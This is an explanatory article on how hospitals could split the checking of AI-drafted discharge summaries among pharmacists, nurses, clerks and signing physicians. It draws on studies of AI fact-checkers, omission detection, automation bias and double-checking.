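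*Field methods in medical record abstraction* describes a medical research project that paid people to extract facts from patients' records. Anyone who fell below 95 percent agreement on an item had to retrain, and the lead reviewer redid the records. When one person scored very low, the lead reviewer redid all of that person's work. A hospital could not do quite the same with summaries, because many of the patients would have gone home, but it could correct the documents and tell the patients' doctors.

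Finally, each reviewer could pass a problem to an expert. This can fail if the expert does not have to respond, as the blanks left in signed notes show. A system that blocks signing until someone has resolved every open question would prevent that failure. The Wisconsin rules are safer in another respect, because some prescriptions went to a pharmacist automatically, without the technician having to recognise that they were difficult.

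### The creatinine and the ibuprofen

The creatinine error in the invented case meets all these conditions. A clerk can see that the draft's 1.1 does not match the laboratory's 1.7 without knowing that creatinine is a measure of kidney function. The instructions need to specify the last result before discharge, because the patient's creatinine might have been 1.1 earlier in her stay, and a clerk who found that result could approve the false claim in good faith. Training should cover such mistakes, along with units and results that the laboratory has corrected. A supervisor can audit the work by looking up the same number.

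The pharmacist needs to know about the corrected creatinine value because it bears on any future apixaban dose, and the physician needs to know if the draft elsewhere describes the patient's kidneys as normal. The clerk can pass the correction on without knowing these reasons if the assignment lists who should receive it.

The ibuprofen error fails this test almost immediately. The clerk can probably find support for the draft's explanation, apixaban, in the emergency doctor's first note. The gastroenterologist may later blame ibuprofen without naming it, for example by writing "NSAID ulcer". NSAID is the abbreviation for the group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. The gastroenterologist may also mention apixaban, since a blood thinner can make an ulcer bleed more without having caused it. A reader without clinical training could easily take that mention as confirmation of the draft.

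A hospital could try to turn the question into a look-up by asking, "What cause does the gastroenterologist's final note give?" This would help, but someone with clinical knowledge would first have to decide that the gastroenterologist's opinion should determine the answer, and the clerk would still have to interpret the note's wording. Auditing would also be harder, because two physicians might disagree about how much apixaban had contributed.

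Letting the clerk refer the problem to an expert would not fix the check either, because a clerk who finds the emergency doctor's note has a source that matches the claim and no reason to ask for help. Claims about causes should therefore go to the physician from the start. If the clerk notices that two notes disagree, they can report the disagreement without deciding which is right.

### Longer records and rarer errors

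All this work is arguably easier than checking a summary of a long hospital stay. The recordings in Zhou and colleagues' study averaged 507 words, while the typical record in Patterson and colleagues' count was nearly 200 times as long before the stay began. Finding the right sentence in a record of that size may be harder than comparing it with the draft.

The medication histories are a partial answer to this objection, since the technicians had to search several incomplete and contradictory sources. But they spent over an hour on each patient, had a pharmacist available, and covered only one topic.

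Research on surgery provides more relevant evidence. Mi, Collins and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of medical record abstraction by non-physicians for orthopedic research*, asked two research coordinators without clinical training to extract facts from the records of 75 knee replacement patients. An orthopaedic surgeon went through records with them, then reviewed their practice attempts until they were accurate. For the test, the coordinators and the surgeon worked separately, guided by a form with key words.

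Both coordinators agreed with the surgeon every time about which knee was replaced and whether both were replaced at once. They agreed with the surgeon less often on questions that required interpretation. One agreed on the knee's alignment for 89 percent of patients and the other for 70 percent. On which part of the joint had the most disease, they agreed with the surgeon for 82 and 75 percent of patients.

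The 70 percent is less worrying than it looks because at least 18 of the coordinator's 21 disagreements with the surgeon must have been cases where the coordinator declined to answer. The coordinator recorded that there was not enough information for 21 patients, while the surgeon did so for only three. In a hospital, those claims would go to an expert, which takes time but does not put a false statement in the summary.

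These results suggest that, at least for well-prepared readers, the type of question matters more than general medical knowledge. They don't settle the objection, because the coordinators worked mainly from notes about one operation rather than a whole hospital record. Training people from outside medicine also takes more effort. *The University of Texas Houston Stroke Registry (UTHSR)* describes a research project that first used health professionals to extract its data and later hired non-clinicians. This changed how much training its organisers had to provide, and they tested the reviewers on 30 records for which they already had the correct answers.

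Hospitals can reduce searching by attaching a source to every look-up claim before the reviewer sees it, as some AI tools already do. This makes the task much more like checking a prescription, but the reviewer then depends on the person or system that chose the source. If the system attaches the laboratory report from the wrong day, even a careful reviewer will confirm the wrong number.

Errors are also much rarer in AI summaries than in the dictated drafts. The speech software made an average of 52 errors per discharge summary, so a transcriptionist found something to correct in almost every sentence. AI summaries in the University of California study averaged about three. A reviewer who checks ten look-up facts may find nothing wrong in summary after summary, and may then start checking less carefully. We can't learn from the transcription study how well people stay attentive when errors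 are this rare. Planting an occasional error would help a hospital find out, as long as someone removed it before the summary left the hospital.

Omissions are a further difficulty. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, a test of five AI scribes, they accounted for 74 to 80 percent of the errors in each product's notes. A clerk can find some omissions, such as the woman's missing biopsy, by checking the summary against the list of outstanding results, without knowing why the biopsy matters. A physician should write a rule in advance for whether every routine blood test on the list belongs in the summary, because that is a clinical decision.

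A hospital may not need a person for some of this work. *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* describes a language model that agreed closely with human reviewers on well-defined facts, reduced the time by more than 90 percent and found an outcome they had missed. A creatinine value may not even need a language model, since software could display it directly, as the Taiwanese handoff tool does with vital signs. A person is more useful when the fact is not in the record or the record is unclear. For example, if a draft lists a clinic visit that does not appear in the booking system, the clerk can telephone the clinic.

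## Giving reviewers AI help

Software can copy a laboratory value into a summary, but a person still has to judge many other claims. AI can help with that in three ways. Source links open the passage in the record behind each claim, which saves searching but leaves the verdict to the reviewer. AI checkers compare each claim with the record and label it supported or not, but a reviewer with narrow expertise may be unable to assess that verdict. Lists of facts that the summary should include help reviewers find omissions, which links and labels can't do.

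### Links from claims to sources

The drafting tool that Grolleau and colleagues tested adds links to source notes as it writes. It writes a first draft from the admission note and the last progress note, then works through the other progress notes in date order and tags each new statement with its source. Each tag links to a whole note, so the reviewer still has to find the right sentence.

Even a link to the exact sentence can mislead, because the sentence may not support the claim. *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches clinic notes for six symptoms that can signal bowel cancer and for a family history of the disease. One AI agent proposes a yes or no for each, with a quotation from the note. Text-matching software then checks whether the quotation is in the note, and a language model separately judges whether it supports the finding. The second check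 is needed because a note may contain the words "rectal bleeding" when the patient denies having any, or when nobody has removed an old problem from a list.

The researchers tested the system on 4,033 possible findings that a clinician had labelled. Of the findings it reported, 85 percent were correct, compared with 76 percent for a single AI agent. It referred only about 60 of its claims (1.5 percent) to a person, but got far more than 60 wrong. So a hospital can't assume that the claims such a system doesn't refer are correct.

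In the invented case, the claim that the team "stopped" apixaban might link to a first-day note reading "stop apixaban, GI bleed". A clerk would probably approve the claim because the note is genuine and uses the same word, but the note doesn't show whether the team meant to stop the drug permanently. Reviewers should be able to answer "this passage doesn't settle it" as well as yes or no.

### How VeriFact checks a summary

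VeriFact is an AI checker from Stanford that compares a hospital summary with the patient's notes. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) illustrate the checker with an AI-written summary about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct.

1. **Split.** A language model rewrites the summary as short claims, such as "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock." It also rewrites all the patient's notes as short facts and stores them in a searchable database.
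2. **Retrieve.** For each claim, the system searches the database for facts with a similar meaning or wording. It ranks them and keeps up to 50, along with the date and type of each note.
3. **Judge.** The model reads the claim beside those facts and labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", with a short explanation.

VeriFact labelled the claim about septic shock "not supported" because, according to the retrieved nursing notes, staff had intubated the man for a procedure. It labelled a claim that he had been vomiting "not addressed" because it retrieved no facts about vomiting. It labelled 27 of the 30 claims "supported".

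Each step can go wrong. One summary listed several tests and then several diseases they had ruled out. The model split this into claims that included "The transthoracic echocardiogram showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis", although an ultrasound of the heart can't show an infection around the eye. A clerk might not notice that this is nonsense. Retrieval can also miss the decisive fact. VeriFact's verdicts were still improving as the number of facts retrieved per claim reached the researchers' limit of 50.

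The judging step treats everything in the record as true, including outdated notes. Showing the model the dates made little difference to the verdicts, which suggests it made little use of them. In the invented case, VeriFact might therefore label the draft's wrong furosemide dose "supported" because it matches the home medication list.

### VeriFact compared with clinicians

To test VeriFact, the Stanford team took a doctor's summary and an AI summary of each of 100 patients' hospital stays and split them into about 13,000 claims and sentences. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each item, and the majority verdict became the reference label. Other clinicians settled cases where all three disagreed. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per verdict.

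The final version of the study appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. VeriFact agreed with the reference labels 93.2 percent of the time, while the highest agreement between individual clinicians was 88.5 percent, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that VeriFact checks facts better than a clinician does.

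Suppose that every clinician is right 94 percent of the time, makes independent mistakes and chooses between only two labels. Two clinicians would then agree on 88.7 percent of claims, but a fourth clinician would agree with the majority of three others on 93.1 percent, because voting removes most individual mistakes. VeriFact's score is therefore about what one more clinician might achieve. The same caution applies to earlier work on medical references by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), in which GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

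VeriFact's best result in the 2025 preprint, 92.7 percent, was for whole sentences, while the clinicians' 88.5 percent was for short claims. On short claims from AI summaries, VeriFact scored 88.8 percent, almost the same as the clinicians.

VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians could also be high even if it missed many of the false claims, because the clinicians accepted most claims in the AI summaries. When at least one clinician marked a short AI-written claim "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 34 percent of the time. Some of this disagreement is inevitable, since the calculation leaves out every claim that all three accepted. But when one clinician disagrees with the other two, agreement is still 33 percent, because one of the three pairs agrees. The three can therefore rarely have rejected a claim unanimously, so the reference labels are least certain for the claims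 on which a reviewer most needs help.

VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, who knew things that were not in the available notes. Agreement on short claims was only 79.2 percent, even when the researchers merged the two negative labels. Chung and colleagues warn that accuracy could fall similarly once a person edits an AI draft. In a divided check, this would happen whenever a nurse added something they had seen at the bedside.

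### The cost of false alarms

An AI checker scored a clinical summary in 22 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for physicians, according to a study described in *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare. But someone then has to deal with whatever the checker flags.

*CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of an AI judge's error flags were real. Its system turns the discharge summaries of patients with psychiatric diagnoses into dated timelines, and then into shorter summaries. The judge flagged 262 possible errors in 52 of these shorter summaries, and human reviewers upheld only 39. On average, each summary had about five flags, of which 4.3 were false alarms.

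If each flag took two and a half minutes to check, as each verdict did in the VeriFact study, five would take more than 12 minutes, and a doctor can sometimes write a summary in 15. Showing the relevant passage beside each flag would save time. Mistaken flags are a further problem for less-expert reviewers. A pharmacist can dismiss one about a drug, but a clerk may have to refer it to an expert or, worse, may "correct" a statement that was right.

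The judge agreed well with people on whether a summary contained any error (kappa 0.77), but it was worse at locating the errors. A hospital could use it to choose which summaries need a closer look, without showing reviewers the individual flags.

### Finding what is missing

VeriFact checks only the claims in a summary, so it can't detect omissions. Other checkers read the source and the note together to look for anything missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues, who also carried out the scribe census, found that this works badly (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026).

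The researchers listed the facts in transcripts of medical consultations and prepared notes that recorded all of them. They then made copies with one error each, removing a fact in 293 and adding or altering something in 202. They tested eight versions of an AI checker, which differed in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the checker gave a score or a yes-or-no answer, and whether the researchers asked it once or eight times.

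For each pair of notes, the checker scored 1 if it rated the flawed copy worse than the clean one and 0.5 if it rated them equally, so guessing would average 0.5. The eight versions averaged 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

A hospital has no clean copy for comparison, so the researchers also measured how often each method flagged a note on its own.

| Method | Flagged notes with an omission | Flagged complete notes |
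|---|---|---|
| Open question, answered with a score (best version) | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Open question, answered yes or no (best version) | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List the facts, then check each one, in separate stages | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check within a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Telling a yes-or-no checker to look for missing information mostly made it flag more notes of both kinds. The model can compare an added statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves no text in the note to compare.

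Fox and colleagues got better results by starting from the transcript. In the staged method, a model that hasn't seen the note lists the facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation. A second step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest. The model then looks for each fact in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The other method gives a single model the same instructions in one prompt and lets it reason longer before it answers.

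The staged method cost $0.45 per note and the single prompt about $0.05. For a narrow reviewer, the staged method may be worth the extra money because it identifies the missing fact and quotes the transcript. The single prompt returns only a score, so the reviewer has to reread the note to find the problem.

Both methods missed most omissions, though they did better on critical ones, catching 39.7 and 58.9 percent. They did worst when the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, usually under another heading. The staged method caught none of 57 such omissions and the single prompt caught four. The researchers suggest checking each section separately, which would suit a hospital that already divides the summary by role.

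The cut-offs also failed on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes. The staged method flagged 51.7 percent of notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4 percent of notes with no confirmed error. The single prompt flagged 85.1 percent and 44.2 percent, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been omissions that the census had missed. A hospital would still need to set the cut-off using its own notes. When the researchers did this for the single prompt, it caught 32.2 percent of notes with a confirmed omission, at a false alarm rate of 5.2 percent. A hospital stay also produces far more text than one consultation, so listing its facts would be harder.

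### Turning an expert question into closed ones

To answer "Is anything important missing?", a reviewer has to know what the next clinician will need. A clerk could answer "Does the summary mention the clindamycin allergy?" just by reading carefully, without knowing that clindamycin is an antibiotic.

Clinicians still have to decide what belongs on the list and which facts are critical. Two AI models that graded the importance of the same details without written guidance agreed little better than chance (kappa 0.18). With a written standard, kappa was 0.66, although that test used different models and details. When a physician on the research team regraded ten facts that the staged method had treated as critical, the physician considered only one critical at first, and six after a second look. Each profession should therefore set the standard for its own scope.

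Once clinicians have written the list, AI can also help answer the questions. Grolleau and colleagues had ten language models vote on whether each summary contained the facts on the physicians' lists. On summaries from one drafting model, the vote agreed with the physician panel better than a single physician did (kappa 0.81 versus 0.67). On summaries from another model, the vote and the single physician did about equally well.

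The form of the answer also matters. When Fox and colleagues gave a model checker the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its ability to tell flawed notes from complete ones rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. People may not behave like the model, but a form with one question per fact seems safer than a list followed by "Is the summary complete?"

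Averaging the answers would lose much of this benefit, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. In one set of notes, the researchers caught 20.6 percent of omissions by flagging any note that lacked a critical fact, but only 7.6 percent by averaging the same verdicts, at the same rate of false alarms.

A well-chosen question can help even a clerk catch a cross-scope error. For example, a hospital could turn its written standard for missing medicines into the question "Does the summary say who will decide whether to restart apixaban, and when?" In the invented case, a clerk could easily see that the answer is no.

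### The kinds of help people over-trust

AI help can also make reviewers less accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied this at Google DeepMind, using general facts instead of patient records. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant had already searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, explained its reasoning, reached a verdict and estimated its confidence. Different groups saw different parts of this material.

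They focused on the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5 percent of the time.

People who saw the assistant's explanation and verdict along with its evidence did best when it was right, scoring 84 to 86 percent, compared with 71.3 percent for people without help. When the assistant was wrong, they did significantly worse than those without help. Showing a verdict with only a confidence estimate also led people to follow the assistant's mistakes.

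Showing people just the search results and selected quotations was the only one of the nine kinds of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. People given this help scored 79.3 percent when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0 percent, compared with 61.5 percent without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

The benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of participants, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Search results and quotations no longer improved accuracy, and the full output with verdicts and confidence reduced it.

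Hospital reviewers would become practised too. Links to passages could still save them time in a long record, even if the links no longer made them more accurate. The study also tested the assistant on its hardest cases. When an AI checker is nearly always right, showing its verdict might do more good than harm, although a reviewer working outside their own field would be unlikely to notice its mistakes.

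VeriFact shows a label with an explanation, much like the help that misled people in this study. A hospital could instead show the retrieved passages first, ask the reviewer for a verdict, and then reveal the label. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on bad AI advice when they had to decide before seeing it.

### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

An AI checker's label is a weak second opinion if the same model wrote the summary. In the version of VeriFact described in the preprint, one Llama model wrote the AI summaries, split them into claims, rewrote the patients' notes as facts and judged the claims. Chung and colleagues gave it separate instructions for each job, but these may not help if the model misreads a phrase the same way every time.

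Suppose the model takes "hold apixaban" to mean that the patient has stopped the drug permanently. It makes this mistake both in the summary and when it turns the note into a stored fact. The checker then labels the summary's claim "supported" because it matches the stored fact. A reviewer can discover the mistake only if the link opens the original note.

It isn't clear how often this happens. For the published study, the team also tried judges from the Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) contains the verdicts, which other researchers could use to see how far the models' mistakes overlap. Zhang and colleagues used a judge that was newer than the writer, but both models belonged to the Gemini family.

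Using another company's model helps only if it has different weaknesses. Fox and colleagues repeated two of their tests with a Gemini model instead of a GPT model. Like the GPT model, it was much better at detecting added or altered content (0.95 to 0.96) than omissions (0.55 to 0.68). Combining several models may help more. Grolleau and colleagues used a vote among ten models, which agreed with physicians better than any of the ten did alone.

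Another option is a checker that doesn't use a language model to judge claims. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes one that combines rules for numbers, negation and dates with a measure of how similar two texts are. It made some mistakes, with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82 on 3,786 claims. Rules like these are better for checking doses and laboratory values than for checking a specialist's opinion about what caused a bleed.

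### Choosing help for each role

No published study appears to have compared these kinds of help across hospital roles, so the choices in this table are inferences from each reviewer's work and from evidence on similar tasks.

| Reviewer | Most useful help | How to present it |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Links to the home list, discharge prescription and specialists' notes, plus a list of every medicine that changed | Original passages first, with any AI verdict hidden until the pharmacist has recorded one |
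| Nurse | A list of care facts that ought to appear, with links to the latest dated assessments | At the bedside, with a way to report that the record itself is wrong |
| Reviewer of look-up facts | One named source for each claim, and closed questions about omissions | Automatic comparison of numbers, an option to answer "the source doesn't settle this", and no AI explanations |
| Final signer | Critical facts that seem to be missing, and passages that contradict the draft | A few specific flags with their sources, and no overall score |

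The reviewer who checks look-up facts should see the least AI opinion, because they are the least able to recognise a persuasive mistake. For the creatinine claim, showing them the two numbers side by side would be enough.

A pharmacist can judge an AI explanation about a drug and might reasonably ask to see it after reaching a verdict. The same pharmacist can't judge an explanation about the wound-care plan, so access to AI explanations should depend on the claim as well as the reviewer's profession.

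The physician who signs last can assess a wider range of flags but has the least time for false alarms. For this physician, the staged method's low false alarm rate may matter more than the single prompt's higher catch rate. The physician could check a flag such as "The summary doesn't mention the pending biopsy" in seconds if it linked to the list of outstanding results.

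## Combining the verdicts and deciding who signs

When the pharmacist, the nurse and the reviewer who checks facts that can be looked up have finished, the hospital has three sets of verdicts and a summary that still needs a signature. The number of errors left in the summary depends on how well each person checked and on which errors no one was assigned to look for.

### The total catch rate

To find the catch rate of the whole process, multiply each scope's share of the errors by the catch rate in that scope, then add up the results:

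Total catch rate = (share 1 × catch rate 1) + (share 2 × catch rate 2) + …

The shares have to add up to 100 percent, so errors that no reviewer is looking for need their own term, with a catch rate of zero. The numbers in this table are invented and cover 100 errors across many AI drafts.

| Scope | Errors | Catch rate | Found | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 35 | 80% | 28 | 7 |
| Nursing care | 15 | 60% | 9 | 6 |
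| Look-up facts | 30 | 90% | 27 | 3 |
| Clinical reasoning and cross-scope errors | 20 | 0% | 0 | 20 |
| All | 100 | 64% | 64 | 36 |

The three reviewers find 64 of the 100 errors. If the hospital audited them only within their own scopes, it would report a catch rate of 80 percent, because the audit would leave out the 20 errors that none of them could see.

If the physician who signs last catches 40 percent of the remaining 36 errors, the total caught rises to about 78. A physician who relaxes because three people have already checked the summary might catch only 10 percent, for a total of about 68. That difference of almost 11 errors is more than the hospital could gain by making any one of the other reviewers perfect.

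Twenty of the remaining errors, more than half, concern clinical reasoning or span more than one reviewer's scope. A signer who looked only for these and caught 14 would do about as well as one who caught 40 percent of all the remaining errors. But these are the hardest errors to catch, and catching 70 percent of them would be difficult even for a physician who no longer has to recheck every dose and date.

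The rule also treats all errors as equally harmful. If each reasoning or cross-scope error counted three times as much as any other, the reviewers' combined catch rate would fall from 64 to 46 percent.

### Why a second check adds less than expected

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the usual argument for checking twice. If one person finds 70 percent of errors, an equally skilled colleague working completely independently will find 70 percent of those the first person missed, so together they find 91 percent. A third such person would bring this to 97.3 percent.

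Two people who never speak to each other can still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose each checker finds 95 percent of the easy errors and 45 percent of the hard ones, and there are equal numbers of both. Each finds 70 percent overall, but together they find only about 85 percent, compared with 91 percent if every error were equally hard to find. The errors that reach the final signer will tend to be the hard ones, so a physician who finds 40 percent of the errors in a fresh draft may find a smaller share in one that others have already corrected.

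The first checker can also sway the second by sharing information, for example by reading out the dose before asking for confirmation. This is called a primed check. In an independent check, the second checker works out the answer without knowing the first checker's.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5 percent of them and an independent check for only 1 percent, or 36 doses. The rest had an incomplete check or none. Among the doses that required a double check, there was no significant link between double-checking and errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours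 per 1,000 doses.

This is evidence against primed checks but not against independent ones, since 36 independent checks are too few to judge. Nurses also double-checked 416 doses when they did not have to, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for these than for doses that one nurse checked alone. They may have paid more attention because they had a reason to ask for help, or the nurses who asked may have been more careful to begin with. An observational study can't separate the two explanations.

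Other research on double-checking is limited. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found 13 studies of very uneven quality. According to Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, only three were of good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the policy.

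An ethnographic study of children's wards, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, helps explain why primed checks are so common. Two nurses had to sign for each medicine, and a primed check was the quickest way to get the second signature. Staff were short of time, and some thought it pointless to recheck a familiar drug for a familiar patient. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Reviewers who see a new AI draft summary for the same patient every morning could easily come to think the same. Software could help by marking claims whose text or source has changed since the last approval.

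### How much a signer might relax

Social loafing is when people put less effort into a task because they share it with others. Cymek's review describes an experiment in which people looked for errors in a document that someone else had already checked. The second checker spent less time on the document and missed more errors when the first was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable. A final signer who learns that the hospital's pharmacists are excellent may therefore check their section less carefully.

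Cymek ran two experiments in which people searched images for rare targets, a task modelled on breast screening. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other. When the second person could not see the first person's marks, neither reduced their effort. When the marks were visible, the second person spent significantly less time searching. In both experiments, the pairs still found more targets than people working alone, so a second check helped even when the second person put in less effort.

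In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects on images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, while the others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot made no mistakes in the first three-quarters of the task, but then it missed five defects. The students who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five, compared with 4.2 for those who worked alone.

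Students in both groups uncovered almost the entire surface of each board and rated their effort as high. The researchers suspect that those who followed the robot looked at the same places with less attention. If so, a hospital can't use records of how long a summary was open or which links a physician clicked to confirm that the physician checked it properly.

Following the robot reduced the catch rate by about a fifth. The same proportional drop would lower the final signer's catch rate in the invented example from 40 to about 31 percent, and the total number of errors caught from 78 to about 75. The drop to 10 percent may therefore be too pessimistic. But primed checks in the children's hospital had no detectable benefit, and a physician who sees three approvals before reading the summary is in a similar position to the second nurse.

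### What residents left in AI drafts

The closest evidence on physicians comes from *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), the simulation that Subramanian and Rosner discussed. The researchers selected 100 general medicine stays of four to eight days at NYU Langone Health. Each stay already had a summary written by a clinician, and the researchers generated another with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using a tool built into the electronic record.

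Ten residents edited the accounts without knowing whether a clinician or the AI had written them. In the three minutes allowed, they tried to make each account complete, concise, cohesive and free of "confabulations", which the researchers used to mean both erroneous entries and hallucinations. The residents changed 31.5 percent of the AI text and 44.8 percent of the clinicians' text.

Eight attending physicians then compared the edited versions, also without knowing the source. Two of them judged each pair, which gave 200 comparisons. On confabulations, they saw no difference in 129, favoured the clinician's version in 52 (only slightly in 43 of these) and the AI version in 19. They rated the AI versions as more complete, but the overall scores did not differ significantly.

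The edited AI versions therefore contained more errors, but the study doesn't show what share the residents had caught, because nobody counted the errors before the editing. The AI drafts may have contained more errors from the start, or the residents may have trusted them too much. The lighter editing fits both explanations, since people make few changes to a draft that looks good, whether or not it is. William Small, the lead author, warned in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* that AI can convince clinicians that what it shows them is correct.

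Some of the errors may have been specific to the tool. The older models could not read a whole record at once, so the tool summarised summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need this workaround. The time limit and the unfamiliar patients may also have affected the results. Since the study, NYU has linked every fact in its AI drafts to a clinical note and planned a randomised trial.

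The attending physicians blamed many of the confabulations on awkward wording and events in the wrong order. In a divided check, the reviewer who checks look-up facts could catch some of the ordering errors by comparing the dates of two events with the record. The final signer would then have fewer errors to find in the same three minutes.

In their commentary on the study, Subramanian and Rosner warn that people who work with AI drafts for long enough may start to imitate them, including their errors and biases. A physician's mistakes would then overlap more with the draft's, so the physician's check would catch fewer of the draft's errors.

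### Conflicting verdicts

In a divided check, letting any reviewer stop a claim by calling it wrong is safer than taking a majority vote. The claim then stays open until the responsible person settles it. A majority vote is reasonable when everyone judges the same claim with similar skill, but here it would let a nurse and a clerk outvote the pharmacist on a dose.

This rule produces more false alarms as more reviewers check each claim. Suppose reviewers wrongly flag 2 percent of correct claims, independently of one another, and each summary contains 40 claims. If one person checks each claim, 55 percent of flawless summaries will have at least one false alarm. If two people check each claim, 80 percent will. Most claims should therefore have one reviewer, with a second, independent check only where an error would be dangerous. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals reserve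 double-checking for higher-risk situations.

Requiring two people to approve a whole summary also has a drawback, since one reviewer's distrust is enough to hold it back. In the Dutch evaluation by Mehri and colleagues, both reviewers trusted 249 of the 292 AI summaries. Under such a rule, the hospital would have held back the other 43 (15 percent), compared with 13 of the physicians' own summaries.

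Reviewers who disagree have often answered different questions or used different sources, so it helps to check for this before deciding who is right. No published study appears to have compared ways of settling these disagreements, and the rules in this table are inferences from the kinds of check involved.

| Disagreement | Rule | Example from the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers used different sources | Compare the sources, then ask the clinician whose plan is in question if they still conflict | The prescription is consistent with "stopped", but the gastroenterologist's plan shows that the team only paused apixaban |
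| The record differs from the patient | Correct both the summary and the record from a fresh observation | An early skin assessment found no injury, but the nurse can see one on the heel |
| A claim is accurate but the treatment seems wrong | Ask the prescriber about the treatment, and change the summary only if the order changes | The pharmacist worries that 40 mg of furosemide is too little |
| The final signer disagrees with a reviewer | Let the signer overrule the reviewer, but require a reason and a source | The physician still believes that apixaban caused the bleed |

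The furosemide example shows why reviewers should separate accuracy checks from clinical checks. If the pharmacist changed the dose in the summary to one that seemed more sensible, the summary would no longer match the prescription, and the patient's own doctor would not know which to believe.

Reviewers can also settle a disagreement by rank before anyone has looked at the evidence. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. A clerk who finds that a consultant has misquoted a laboratory result is in an even weaker position. If the form requires a source for every correction, the clerk only has to attach the laboratory report, and the consultant has to respond to the report.

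### Claims without an owner

Some claims fall outside every reviewer's scope. A draft might mention that the patient refused a blood transfusion or that her daughter makes decisions for her. If each reviewer assumes that someone else will check such a claim, any error in it goes uncaught. In the invented example, suppose 5 of the 30 errors in look-up facts are in claims assigned to nobody. The reviewers then catch about 60 errors instead of 64, even though each of them is as careful as before.

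The simplest rule is to send every unassigned claim to the final signer, marked as unchecked. The hospital should also record these claims, because any kind that keeps recurring should probably be assigned to a reviewer. Refusals of treatment, for example, could go to the nurse. Each item on the list of facts that a summary should include also needs an assigned reviewer, or its omission can go unnoticed.

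Joint ownership is only slightly better. When a claim draws on two scopes, one named person should be responsible for the answer, even if two people supply the evidence. The pharmacist could be that person for the status of apixaban.

### When a reviewer can't judge

Reviewers also need a way to decline to give a verdict. In *Think Like a Doctor*, Won, Kook and Jo (2026) describe a study in which a specialist often did so. They had built software that simulates a patient and wanted to know whether its vague answers were realistic. Three physicians read 41 conversations, each with two possible final replies, and either chose the reply more like a real patient's or marked the two as comparable.

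One of the three, a gastroenterologist, chose "comparable" in 22 of the 41 cases, mostly those outside the specialty. A gastrointestinal specialist in the study said it was harder to recognise a typical patient in respiratory or circulatory cases, having not seen such cases for many years.

The gastroenterologist's agreement with one colleague was 34 percent across all 41 cases, but 68 percent in the 19 cases where the gastroenterologist made a choice. Agreement with the other colleague rose from 29 to 63 percent. Won and colleagues conclude that the physicians disagreed because of the limits of their specialties, not because of any real conflict over what was realistic.

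That is plausible, but the rise is weak evidence that the gastroenterologist judged better within the specialty. Removing 22 answers of "comparable" raises agreement if the colleagues usually picked a side. The two colleagues agreed with each other about 42 percent of the time in both sets of cases, so the 19 cases were not easier for everyone. The gastroenterologist also preferred the same software in 18 of the 19, so it is hard to tell expertise from a consistent preference.

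The design of the form is more relevant to hospitals than the agreement rates. A rating of "comparable" could mean that the two replies were equally realistic or that the physician couldn't tell. If a hospital's form offered only "correct" and "incorrect", a pharmacist who did not understand a claim about wound care would have to guess, and a guess of "correct" would look the same as a real approval. The form should offer "this is outside my scope" and "I did not have time to check" as well as "the source doesn't settle this".

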